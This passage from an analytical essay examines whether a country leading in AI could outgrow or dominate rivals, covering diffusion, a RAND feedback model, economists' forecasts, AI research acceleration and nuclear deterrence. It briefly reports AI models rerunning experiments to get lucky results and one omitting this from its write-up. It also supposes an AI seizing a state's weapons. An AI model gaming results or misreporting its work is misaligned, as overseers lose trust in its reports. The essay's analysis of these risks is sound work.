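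But the losses need not be equal. If the larger economy fell to a quarter of its output and the smaller one only to half, outputs of 60 and 40 would become 15 and 20, leaving the former leader with the smaller economy. A country whose AI depends on foreign chip machinery could easily lose more than its rivals do. Davidson later noted that firms like ASML also have a strong bargaining position because they can wait a few months and deal with the runner-up.

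### Whether copying keeps up with invention

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is diffusion, meaning that followers can copy technology the leader has to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century partly because they could adopt existing technology. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, with a graph of how performance rose with the computing power spent on answering, made such systems easier to reproduce. Rivals can also buy chips and robots and take them apart.

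A government that wanted to stop its technology from spreading abroad would have to block profitable sales. When an American firm sells new technology to a German one, both firms gain, but Germany also learns something about how to make it. The United States gets richer in absolute terms but loses some of its future share of the world economy. Competing American firms have no reason to care about that share, and Davidson thinks many Americans would dislike a policy that made everyone poorer in order to shut out other democracies. He can imagine a serious effort to block such sales if a small group seized power in a coup and used obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy. He can also imagine the United States and its allies extending their export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries, or a bloc led by China doing the same to them.

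By default, he expects a lot of diffusion to other countries. American AI would be most valuable when combined with factories, manual workers and raw materials, most of which are abroad. For example, AI systems built in America would teach German workers in German factories how to make better robots. Those robots, and any robots they built, would be in Germany. An American ban on such services would cost AI companies much of their revenue and might hand the business to Chinese competitors.

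Some rich countries use AI heavily even though they are not the leading AI power. Anthropic (2025) found that Singapore used the company's AI 4.6 times as much as expected from its population, and Canada 2.9 times. But use was closely correlated with national income, and the company warned that AI could reverse the recent trend of poorer countries catching up with richer ones.

Kokotajlo agreed that much of the production would happen abroad, but doubted that this would protect anyone. He noted that European colonisers also built factories, mines and railways on other people's land, often through trade. Davidson found the comparison chilling, but answered that the host governments could tax what the factories produced.

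They disagreed more sharply about speed. Kokotajlo had claimed in 2019 that leaks and spying would not speed up with research, and he now extended this to copying in general. He argued that if AI made one country's technology advance 100 times faster than normal, human engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to take a product apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. He also expected less spying, because AI systems would hold the secrets instead of human employees who might leak them.

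Davidson saw no reason why AI would speed up copying less than invention. Someone copying a product starts with clues about how to make it, and AI can help with copying too. Goods would also travel faster, and firms would adopt them sooner. He accepted that spying might decline, but thought that technology spreads mostly through selling and publishing.

Suppose that, in the hyperbolic example, copying lets the smaller economy close 10% of the output gap each year, in addition to its own growth. That rate could stay fixed, as Kokotajlo's view implies, or rise in proportion to the leader's growth rate, as Davidson's suggests. The table gives the larger economy's share of combined output under each assumption.

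| Year | No copying | Copying at a fixed rate | Copying that speeds up with growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% | 58% |
| 9 | 86% | 69% | 55% |
| 9.9 | 98% | 91% | 54% |

If the rate of copying stays fixed, the leader still ends up with nearly everything, only later, whereas if copying speeds up, the leader loses ground. The two cases differ by only two percentage points in year 5, so a steady balance halfway through a takeoff would be weak evidence that the balance will last.

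*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading and a following AI programme, and assumes that copying closes a fixed 10.6% of the gap in AI ability each month. Copying at first supplies 81% of the follower's progress, but a leader at full speed stays ahead. When both sides move at steady speeds, the gap levels off at (ν − a)/δ, where ν is the leader's speed, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. The gap therefore widens if research speeds up more than copying does.

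Gan chose the 10.6% rate to fit a hypothetical scenario rather than measuring it, and it is far faster than the rate in the table. If economies copied each other that quickly, the smaller one would come within about 1% of the larger by year 3 and stay there almost until year 10. Factories surely take longer to copy than training methods, but nobody knows how much longer once AI is doing the copying.

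Kokotajlo and Davidson eventually found that they had made different assumptions about other countries' access to AI. Kokotajlo assumed that one country had superhuman AI and the others had only human workers. He agreed that if Germany, France and Brazil each had a comparable AI workforce, copying might speed up almost as much as invention. Davidson had assumed that other countries would have good AI of their own or could buy access to the leader's. Much of the dispute is therefore about how far behind the followers' AI would be, and whether the leader would sell its best systems to people who wanted to copy its products.

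Davidson conceded that six months could be a huge gap during a fast intelligence explosion, perhaps like having 1,000 times as many researchers who each think four times faster. Germany might then be unable to catch up using Chinese AI. But he argued that software improvements must eventually end, and the followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's. They could catch up if the industrial expansion still had years to go. Kokotajlo expected the software improvements and the industrial expansion to overlap, so the leader would by then have more than half of the economic capacity that mattered for further growth. He thought even a country as small as Israel might outgrow everyone else from a six-month lead if nobody attacked or embargoed it.

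Sarma and colleagues note that the dispute about how quickly advanced AI would spread may be hard to settle gradually, because today's adoption figures are weak evidence about systems that could remove obstacles to their own deployment. They also cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that past technological revolutions favoured the country that spread a new technology through its economy, which was not always the country that invented it. If Ding is right, one country could lead in AI research while another leads in growth.

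### Setting a precedent

Davidson's last objection is that outgrowing the world might set a dangerous precedent. If 100 people each controlled an equal share of output, 51 of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc, since they could be among the 25 left out next.

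He offers several replies. People might take the risk anyway, as they do when they stage coups. Members of a bloc might use AI to make binding promises not to split again. A shared ideology, such as democracy, might justify excluding outsiders without justifying a later split among members. And if a single country outgrows the world, its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away. He finds the last two most convincing. The reply about government depends on the state staying stronger than its richest citizens, which is less certain if a few of them own most of the machines.

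Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a concerted and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He isn't sure that any country would make that effort. (RAND has modelled a similar feedback between two rival blocs.)

Davidson thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the rest of the world, but he still finds it "strikingly plausible". A company is easier to coordinate than a country, so it could more easily refuse sales that would help its rivals catch up. However, it would have difficulty acquiring enough factories and machines. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months before its rivals caught up in AI would need to double its stock every month, which would bring it to $512 trillion. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of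 about a year just after AI could do all human work, and at that rate the company would need almost nine years. He later decided that the estimate should start from the more powerful AI expected after a software intelligence explosion, which made the company's chances look better.

### Why most economists don't expect such growth

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect even AI of this kind to speed up growth much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. Their median forecast for American growth was 2.5% a year. They also considered a rapid scenario for 2030 in which AI outperforms people at many tasks and robots can do nearly all industrial jobs faster than humans. In that scenario, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5%, with an 80% range from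 1% to 7%.

These rates are far too low for one country to outgrow the rest. In the earlier example, the leading country is 14 years ahead of its rival and has 60% of their combined output. If growth rises to 3.5%, its share rises to about 62%. At 7%, the top of the economists' range, its share rises to about 72%.

The economists pointed out that electricity, cars and computers took decades to raise productivity after they came into wide use. Power plants and data centres take years to build, and so do factories for robots. Some expected ageing populations and trade wars to offset part of the gain, and several noted that no developed economy has ever sustained growth of 10% or more. (That last reason is weaker than it looks, because no economy has ever been able to manufacture workers.)

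Faster progress in AI would not necessarily change their minds. In the full paper of the same name, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Published estimates are just as far apart. The paper cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. It also cites Erdil and Besiroglu, who give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

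The most developed argument for slow growth concerns *weak links*, tasks that hold back total output however well an economy does everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if a group of tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed. If those tasks make up a share s of the economy, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

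where σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2% if σ is one half. Thinking work that people could do remotely makes up about a third. Making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer.

They also simulate future growth with automation feeding back into research. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth nears 10% by 2040 and explodes around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Charles Jones similarly argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that nearly all of these weak links must be eliminated before growth takes off.

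The weak-links argument mostly implies a delay to Davidson's scenario. It rules the scenario out only if some essential work can never be automated, whereas Davidson assumes that AI and robots can do everything. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also expects a much shorter delay. It finds that growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback from better technology and higher research spending outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors is enough to send output towards infinity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads quickly enough.

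Human oversight might be the last remaining bottleneck on growth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99% of the work, the 1% that is essential human oversight will hold back explosive growth. A government trying to outgrow its rivals would then be tempted to cut oversight, which would leave it with less control over the AI systems running its economy.

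## A model of when a temporary lead becomes permanent

Copying is one of several forces that act on a country's lead in AI, and the forces that widen a lead can strengthen one another. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) combines the main forces in a model of two rival blocs, a leader and a follower, to examine when the leader's head start fades and when it reinforces itself.

Sytsma, an economist at RAND, calls the self-feeding case a *decisive economic advantage* (DEA). In a DEA, economic feedback widens an initial lead until no policy open to the follower could restore the balance in time to matter. A DEA differs from Bostrom's DSA because Sytsma leaves open whether the richer bloc could turn its wealth into military or political control. A bloc can have a DEA while it is barely ahead, because the definition depends on whether the gap is widening, not on its size.

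### Three gaps that feed one another

The model tracks three gaps between the leading bloc and the follower. The technology gap (Δx) compares how good their AI is, the deployment gap (Δz) compares how much AI adds to their workforces, and the hardware gap (Δh) compares how many chips, data centres and power stations they have to run it on. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader-to-follower ratio. A gap of zero means the blocs are level, and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. Doubling a gap squares the ratio.

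The gaps change each year by these amounts:

Change in Δx = φ + λx × Δx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

Change in Δz = ξ + ρ × Δx + λz × Δz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

Change in Δh = ψ + μ × Δy + λh × Δh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the head start, an outside advantage that lasts 3 to 24 months and then fades. The three λs represent *self-feedback*. If λx is negative, the technology gap closes by itself, mainly because the follower copies the leader. At λx = −0.14, the gap would halve in about five years. If λx is positive, the gap grows faster as it widens, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion.

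The other symbols link the gaps to each other. Running AI widely produces data and experience that improve it (β), and businesses deploy better AI more widely (ρ). A bloc with higher income per person spends more on hardware (μ), and Δy is the gap in that income. When the leader's deployment lead exceeds its hardware lead, it can't run all the AI its businesses want, and τ sets how strongly this shortage holds deployment back. A bloc learns only from the AI it runs, so the first equation uses the smaller of Δz and Δh.

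If investors quickly build the extra factories that better technology makes worthwhile, and hardware is not scarce, Δy equals Δx + Δz. If they build slowly, part of the income gap appears only later.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations | "Development flywheel" | "Stable gap" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λx | Technology self-feedback | −0.30 to 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| λz | Deployment self-feedback | −0.36 to −0.09 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
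| λh | Hardware self-feedback | −0.37 to −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| β | Learning from deployment | 0 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| ρ | Deployment from better AI | 0 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| μ | Hardware from higher income | 0.003 to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| τ | Drag from scarce hardware | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Sytsma made up the cases in the last two columns to show how the model behaves. He based some of the ranges loosely on history. Smartphones, for example, took four years to spread from 10% to 50% of people, and a chip factory takes two and a half to six and a half years to build. The range for μ runs from roughly today's spending on AI infrastructure, a few tenths of a percent of world output, to a wartime effort of 10%. There was no precedent for β and ρ, so he let them be anything from 0 to 1.

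### The condition when hardware is plentiful

Suppose the head start has faded, hardware doesn't limit the leader, and both λx and λz are negative, so each gap would close if nothing added to it. Let r be the deployment gap divided by the technology gap.

The technology gap widens if learning outweighs copying, which happens when r is greater than |λx|/β. (The bars mean the size of the number without its minus sign.) The deployment gap widens when r is less than ρ/|λz|. Both gaps can widen together only if some value of r meets both requirements, so |λx|/β must be smaller than ρ/|λz|. Rearranged, this is

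β × ρ > λx × λz

The left side is the strength of the loop between technology and deployment, and the right side is the product of the two decay rates. A head start of any size eventually grows if the condition holds and fades if it doesn't.

For the development flywheel, the left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04. When the two gaps are equal, each grows at 0.9 − 0.2, or 70% a year, and so doubles in about a year. A bloc with twice its rival's technology would have four times as much as its rival after one year and sixteen times as much after two. Sytsma designed this case to show that the links between technology and deployment can be enough by themselves to make a lead grow. It has no intelligence explosion, its AI is no more productive than a human worker, and followers copy quickly.

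The gap is not stable here. The left side of the stability condition is 0.08 and the right side is 0.0225, so with plentiful hardware the gaps would double about every five years.

### How scarce hardware changes it

Hardware becomes scarce in the stable-gap case. If the three gaps start out equal, the deployment gap initially grows 25% a year while the hardware gap shrinks 5% a year, so the leader soon wants to run more AI than its hardware can support.

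The hardware gap then takes the place of the deployment gap, both in learning and in income. It changes each year by μ × (Δx + Δh) + λh × Δh, which is the same as μ × Δx + (λh + μ) × Δh. The earlier argument still works with μ in place of ρ and λh + μ in place of λz, so the gaps widen if

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

This loop runs through investment. Income pays for hardware, hardware allows more deployment, deployment improves the AI, and better AI raises income.

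In the stable-gap case, the left side is now 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.010, and the right side is −0.15 × −0.10, or 0.015. The condition fails, so the gaps halve about every 32 years, whereas without scarce hardware they would have doubled every five. In the flywheel case, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the gaps still widen, but they double every four and a half years instead of every year.

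Scarcity can therefore protect a follower, but only if the leader doesn't invest its extra income in hardware fast enough to escape the scarcity. A leader that does can end up in a position that the poorer bloc can't afford to reach. Slow capital markets delay these outcomes but don't change the conditions for either.

### Four thousand runs

Sytsma then ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years in each run and picking each value at random from its range. He tried four lengths of head start, with fast and slow capital adjustment. He used a 100-fold income gap by year 20 as the marker for an extreme outcome, which would require the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

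| Head start | Gaps converge (fast / slow capital) | 100-fold gap (fast / slow capital) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% / 23.6% | 45.8% / 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% / 22.2% | 52.8% / 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% / 20.0% | 56.6% / 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% / 20.2% | 62.0% / 58.4% |

The share of runs that converge stays near 20% whatever the head start. It has to, since neither condition contains the head start, and the small differences look like chance. A longer head start mainly makes the extreme outcome arrive within 20 years more often. Even so, with fast capital, a head start eight times as long raises the share only from 46% to 62%. (A three-month head start here means three months in which the leader enjoys an outside advantage. It does not mean that the follower is three months behind.)

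Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. Another 80 reached it through hardware investment, and only two through the flywheel alone. Flywheel runs usually hit a hardware limit as deployment grows, and then need the investment loop to continue. The runs with an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to reach the 100-fold gap, and the others generally took longer.

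### How much of the result comes from the assumptions

The range for λx is 0.80 wide, and 0.50 of it lies above zero, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 draws contain an intelligence explosion before the simulation starts. All of these diverge, because when λx is positive, the right-hand side of each condition is zero or less, while the left-hand side is positive.

About 78% of the explosive draws reached a 100-fold gap, but only about 5% of the remaining 1,500 or so did, and more than half of those remaining draws converged. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but put the chance of a positive λx at 10% would expect a 100-fold gap about 13% of the time, compared with 51% in Sytsma's simulations. His headline figures therefore depend mostly on how far he let the range for λx extend above zero, and he says they are not forecasts.

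The upper limit of 0.50 is also weakly supported. AI software has recently been doubling in efficiency about every six months, or 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. Sytsma supposed that automating AI research would make these gains four times faster for the leader. He assumed that half of the extra progress would matter to the wider economy and that a quarter of the resulting advantage would survive copying. That gives 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4, or about 0.53, which he rounded down.

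This number also seems to be the wrong kind of quantity for λx, because the calculation gives a fixed amount by which the technology gap would grow each year, while λx multiplies the gap. The two give the same growth only when Δx is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. If the 0.53 were a fixed yearly addition, and copying removed 15% of the gap a year, the lead would still become enormous, but it would level off when the leader's technology was about 34 times as good.

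The ranges for β and ρ matter too. Their product averages 0.25, while the product of the decay rates averages about 0.034 in the draws without an explosion. Most of those draws would also diverge if hardware were plentiful, and so many of them converge mainly because it is scarce. There is no evidence for links as strong as these ranges assume.

About 28% of all runs count as divergent but never reach the 100-fold gap. After 20 years, the leader's income in these runs is on average only 1.3 times the follower's. The gap may be widening, but a 30% lead in income after two decades of AI competition is not very decisive.

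The model is also linear, so copying removes the same percentage of a small gap as of a large one. In reality, a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote that if catch-up strengthened as the gap widened, the gap would become very large but stay finite. Suppose the technology gap would otherwise grow at 10% a year, and extra copying takes away 0.05 × Δx². The gap stops growing at Δx = 2, where the leader's technology is about seven times as good as the follower's. If the extra copying takes away only 0.02 × Δx², the gap stops growing at Δx = 5, where the leader's technology is nearly 150 times as good. Stronger catch-up therefore keeps the gap from growing forever, but the gap may still become large enough to be decisive.

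Several of the model's simplifications could matter more than any of its numbers. It assumes that the two blocs do not trade in goods and services, and that no outsiders join the follower to balance the leader. It also assumes that AI systems do what their owners want, so the leader's economy never becomes one that nobody controls. Sytsma relaxes another assumption, that AI can completely replace human workers. While people still do much of the work, extra deployment adds less to output and the feedback is weaker, but this protection disappears as AI takes over more of the economy.

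### What the follower can still do

In further simulations, the follower acts only once the leader's income is five times its own. One policy, *full-stack denial*, combines tight controls on advanced chips with restrictions on the supply chains the leader needs to expand its infrastructure. A milder policy, *ecosystem containment*, keeps the leader's AI out of other countries through standards, procurement rules and limits on access to platforms.

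| Policy, begun at a fivefold gap | 100-fold gap avoided, with an intelligence explosion | 100-fold gap avoided, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where strong denial failed to prevent a 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years in the explosive cases and 6.9 years in the others. Denial does little against an explosion because even the strong version lowers λx by only 0.06. In explosive cases λx can be as high as 0.50, so it stays positive in most of them. Starting earlier helps somewhat, and strong denial then prevents the extreme outcome in about a quarter of explosive cases.

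Sytsma concludes that when a follower acts may matter more than how forcefully it acts. This fits the explosive cases better than the others. Without an explosion, strengthening denial at the fivefold mark triples its success rate, and strong denial works about equally well over a range of early starting points. (These percentages come from only about 80 runs, since so few reached a 100-fold gap without an explosion.)

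The model also represents these policies as changes to its parameters, but in practice a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income would have to restrict the leader's chips, learning and investment at once. It could do that only if the leader still depended on it or its allies for something hard to replace. If it could, the lead would not fit Sytsma's definition of a DEA very well, because the follower would have had a workable policy.

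### A change that nobody has to notice

In this model, the most important event is when the leader crosses the threshold beyond which leads grow instead of fading. This may not be noticeable when it happens, since the leader doesn't have to invent anything or reach a particular size to cross it.

The stable-gap case shows that a small increase in investment can turn a shrinking lead into a growing one. With μ at 0.05, which corresponds to roughly 5% of output going into AI hardware, the leader's advantage shrinks by about 2% a year. If μ rises to 0.07, the left side of the condition becomes 0.014 and the right side 0.012, and the advantage grows by a little under 1% a year. It would be hard to tell these two cases apart from incomes or benchmark scores for a decade or more. But if hardware later became plentiful, a gap that had once been closing would start to double about every five years.

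Sytsma therefore recommends watching the strength of the feedback as well as the size of the lead. Watching the feedback means tracking how fast a bloc deploys AI, how much of its income it invests in hardware, and how much its models improve from use.

A lead that crosses the line can still be undone, since governments can change the numbers again. Without an intelligence explosion, the follower usually still has a remedy when the leader is five times as rich. With an intelligence explosion, most of the chance to prevent the extreme outcome is gone by then, and it may have gone while the leader still looked like an ordinary front-runner. The decisive juncture would then be a period that begins without any visible sign and ends before the gap looks large. This is consistent with a gradual takeoff, because all three gaps change smoothly throughout.

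### Whether the explosive term is positive yet

The present sign of λx therefore matters a great deal. λx is positive only if the bloc with better AI gains enough extra speed to outweigh both copying and the growing difficulty of new discoveries. AI can speed up AI research without meeting this condition.

AI clearly speeds up AI research. Staff from the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current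 acceleration. Including other developers' models lowered the estimated speedup to 1.4 times.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check the whole argument because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Sytsma's formula gives a λx of about 0.17 for a twofold speed-up instead of his fourfold one. The formula assumes that only the leader has AI that can automate research, but the leading developers' rivals are only months behind and have much the same tools.

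Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer a more useful test. They ask what would happen if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Progress would still accelerate if

a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in algorithms directly changes the pace of discovery. It is usually below 1 because ideas get harder to find. The same improvement raises AI ability by c percent, and each 1% increase in ability raises the pace of discovery by b percent. The product b × c therefore measures the strength of the loop in which better AI does more research.

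Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents came out. By that measure the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, though the figure has been rising.

This bears directly on λx. Take two blocs with the same number of researchers and the same computing power, one of them further along the same path. If a + b × c is below 1, the bloc in front improves by a smaller percentage each year than the one behind, and the gap closes even if nobody copies anything. If the sum is above 1, the bloc in front pulls away unless copying is fast enough to stop it. So λx can't be positive until the test of Cunningham and colleagues is met, and it could stay negative for some time afterwards.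 (A leader with more computing power might still pull away, but in Sytsma's model that belongs to the hardware loop.)

The 9% figure is below the 15% threshold, so λx is probably still negative. The gap is too small to be confident of this, because the data are poor and the estimate came out in September, before METR's assessment.

Direct tests of whether AI can do research by itself also suggest that the loop is still incomplete. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of graphics processor time each to invent a better training method. Epoch AI compared their results with a recently published human method that the models had never seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not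 improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs to get better-looking results by luck. Fable 5's write-up mentioned this only in passing, and Sol's left it out, so people had to check everything. Two newer models that had probably seen the human method in training did better but still did not match it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, although it is improving very fast. Their evidence comes from a single method, and the companies have since released stronger models.

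This is consistent with METR's finding, because a company can double its pace with AI that invents very little, as long as people supply the ideas. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from 30 November 2026, describes that division of labour. AI agents write code, fix infrastructure and run experiments, and in some projects they test their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge the results. If those last two tasks continue to need people, they will be a weak link in the loop. If AI learns to do them well, b could rise quickly.

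A shortage of computing power might hold back the loop instead. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how far extra thinking can make up for such a shortage in AI research, and gets opposite answers from two models. In the first, thinking substitutes easily for computing, so AI researchers could keep accelerating without more chips. The second accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, and finds that thinking hardly substitutes for computing at all. If the second is right, software alone is unlikely to make λx positive. A bloc with far more chips could still pull ahead through the hardware loop, but that loop is slower, and Sytsma's denial policies are much better at stopping it.

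Some observers expect the answer to change soon. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI less than a year away from fully automating its own improvement. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

Nobody seems to measure λx, and it has been hard to tell when models cross even the thresholds that companies do monitor. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published that judgement on 5 November, almost four months later, and needed access to Anthropic's private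 data to reach it.

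## Whether superior technology can overcome deterrence, sabotage and alliances

Sytsma's model leaves open whether a much richer bloc could control a poorer one, and the Korean peninsula suggests that wealth alone might not be enough. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic output of North Korea, yet they have had little success in making its government do anything it strongly opposes. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave this example in an interview with 80,000 Hours in March 2026. He and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think nuclear weapons are a large part of the reason. (It isn't a clean example, because North Korea was already hard to coerce before it had any.)

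To dominate other countries, a country that leads in AI still has to turn its AI into weapons and intelligence that its armed forces actually use. It then has to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons before those rivals can stop it, and afterwards make the people it has beaten obey.

### Why a few surviving weapons are enough

Nuclear deterrence depends on *second-strike capability*, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. An attacker could try to take that ability away by destroying the whole arsenal at once, cutting leaders off from their forces, or shooting down whatever the surviving forces launch. Pimpale (2026) notes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that military planners have long considered surprise attacks on an enemy's arsenal, which could start and end a war between great powers within hours.

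The attacker has to be extremely reliable. Suppose the defender has 300 missiles, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average three survive, and the attacker has only a 5% chance of destroying them all. At 99.9% per missile, that chance is still only 74%.

Imperfect measures can add up, though. If the attacker also has defences that stop 80% of the surviving missiles, the chance that nothing gets through rises from 5% to 55% in the first case, and from 74% to 94% in the second. (Real failures would probably not be independent. A decoy that fools the attacker's software once may fool it everywhere.)

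How many retaliatory missiles an attacker would accept is a political question on which experts disagree. Most academics think destroying 90% of an arsenal is nearly pointless, because the other 10% would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long followed damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Both views assume that whoever orders the attack cares about the cities. An AI system that had taken control of a state's weapons might care only about its data centres, in which case a threat to cities would not deter it.

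Nuclear deterrence is also better at preventing invasion than at preventing a rival's economic growth. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrent still works. A government might threaten nuclear war to prevent an invasion, but it probably wouldn't do so because a rival's economy was growing at 30% a year. A leader could therefore outgrow everyone else while the nuclear balance protected it, and try to overturn that balance only once it had most of the world's factories.

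### Whether AI could find the weapons or stop them

The best-known case that AI could do all this is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He argued that superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy an adversary's nuclear deterrent before the adversary could use it. Better sensors would find even the quietest submarines, swarms of drones the size of mice would sabotage weapons behind enemy lines, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

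Submarines are probably the hardest of these targets. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of wakes. But Winter-Levy points out that covering the oceans would take an enormous number of underwater drones and sensors, some in hostile waters, and that a defender can fool the sensors by playing recordings of submarines. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so finding most of them is not enough. He cites a paper by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

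That forecast may depend on how fast science moves. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI has sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. Stefanick's 20 years could then shrink to two. Progress in hiding submarines would speed up too, but a navy keeps a submarine's hull for decades, while it can update its search software every week. The paper offers this scenario as an illustration and does not predict when it might happen.

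Missile launchers on trucks look more vulnerable. The United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI could use them to shrink the area it would have to search and bomb. But the defences are cheap. Lalwani cites work by Thomas MacDonald on countermeasures such as hanging netting over roads and building decoy trucks, neither of which requires AI as good as the attacker's.

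Missile defence has less than half an hour to stop warheads that travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, surrounded by decoys that cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy said that the United States was considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Aschenbrenner's robot factories would completely change these costs. They would also be hard to hide, which would give rivals time to build more missiles or find other ways to deliver a bomb, such as the nuclear-powered torpedo Russia is already developing.

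Cyberattacks on the networks that carry launch orders are the hardest threat to assess. AI might be able to breach them, but states use redundant systems, some of which may not be digital, and some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. Retaliation may not require a new order. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister on what to do if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system that was supposed to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead. A cyberattack might be more useful for delaying retaliation while other weapons reach their targets than for preventing it.

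An attacker can't rehearse these methods against the real target. It can't practise destroying every submarine at once, and testing malicious software on a rival's launch network could look like the start of a war. It would have to rely on simulations, whose accuracy is limited by what it knows about systems the rival keeps secret. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Better AI would improve the simulations, but the president would still be risking their own country's cities on a method that had never been used.

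For Winter-Levy, the most important question is whether AI creates new military advantages faster than rivals can adapt. If a country filled the ocean with sensors, its rivals would notice and respond, but they might not know if it became much better at analysing data it already collected. A hidden advance like this could give the country an opportunity to attack, even in a gradual takeoff.

### Whether rivals would fall far enough behind

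Aschenbrenner's estimate of the necessary lead is close to Kokotajlo's, and he draws on the 1991 Gulf War to make it. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. In a rapid intelligence explosion, he thinks a lead of months could be enough.

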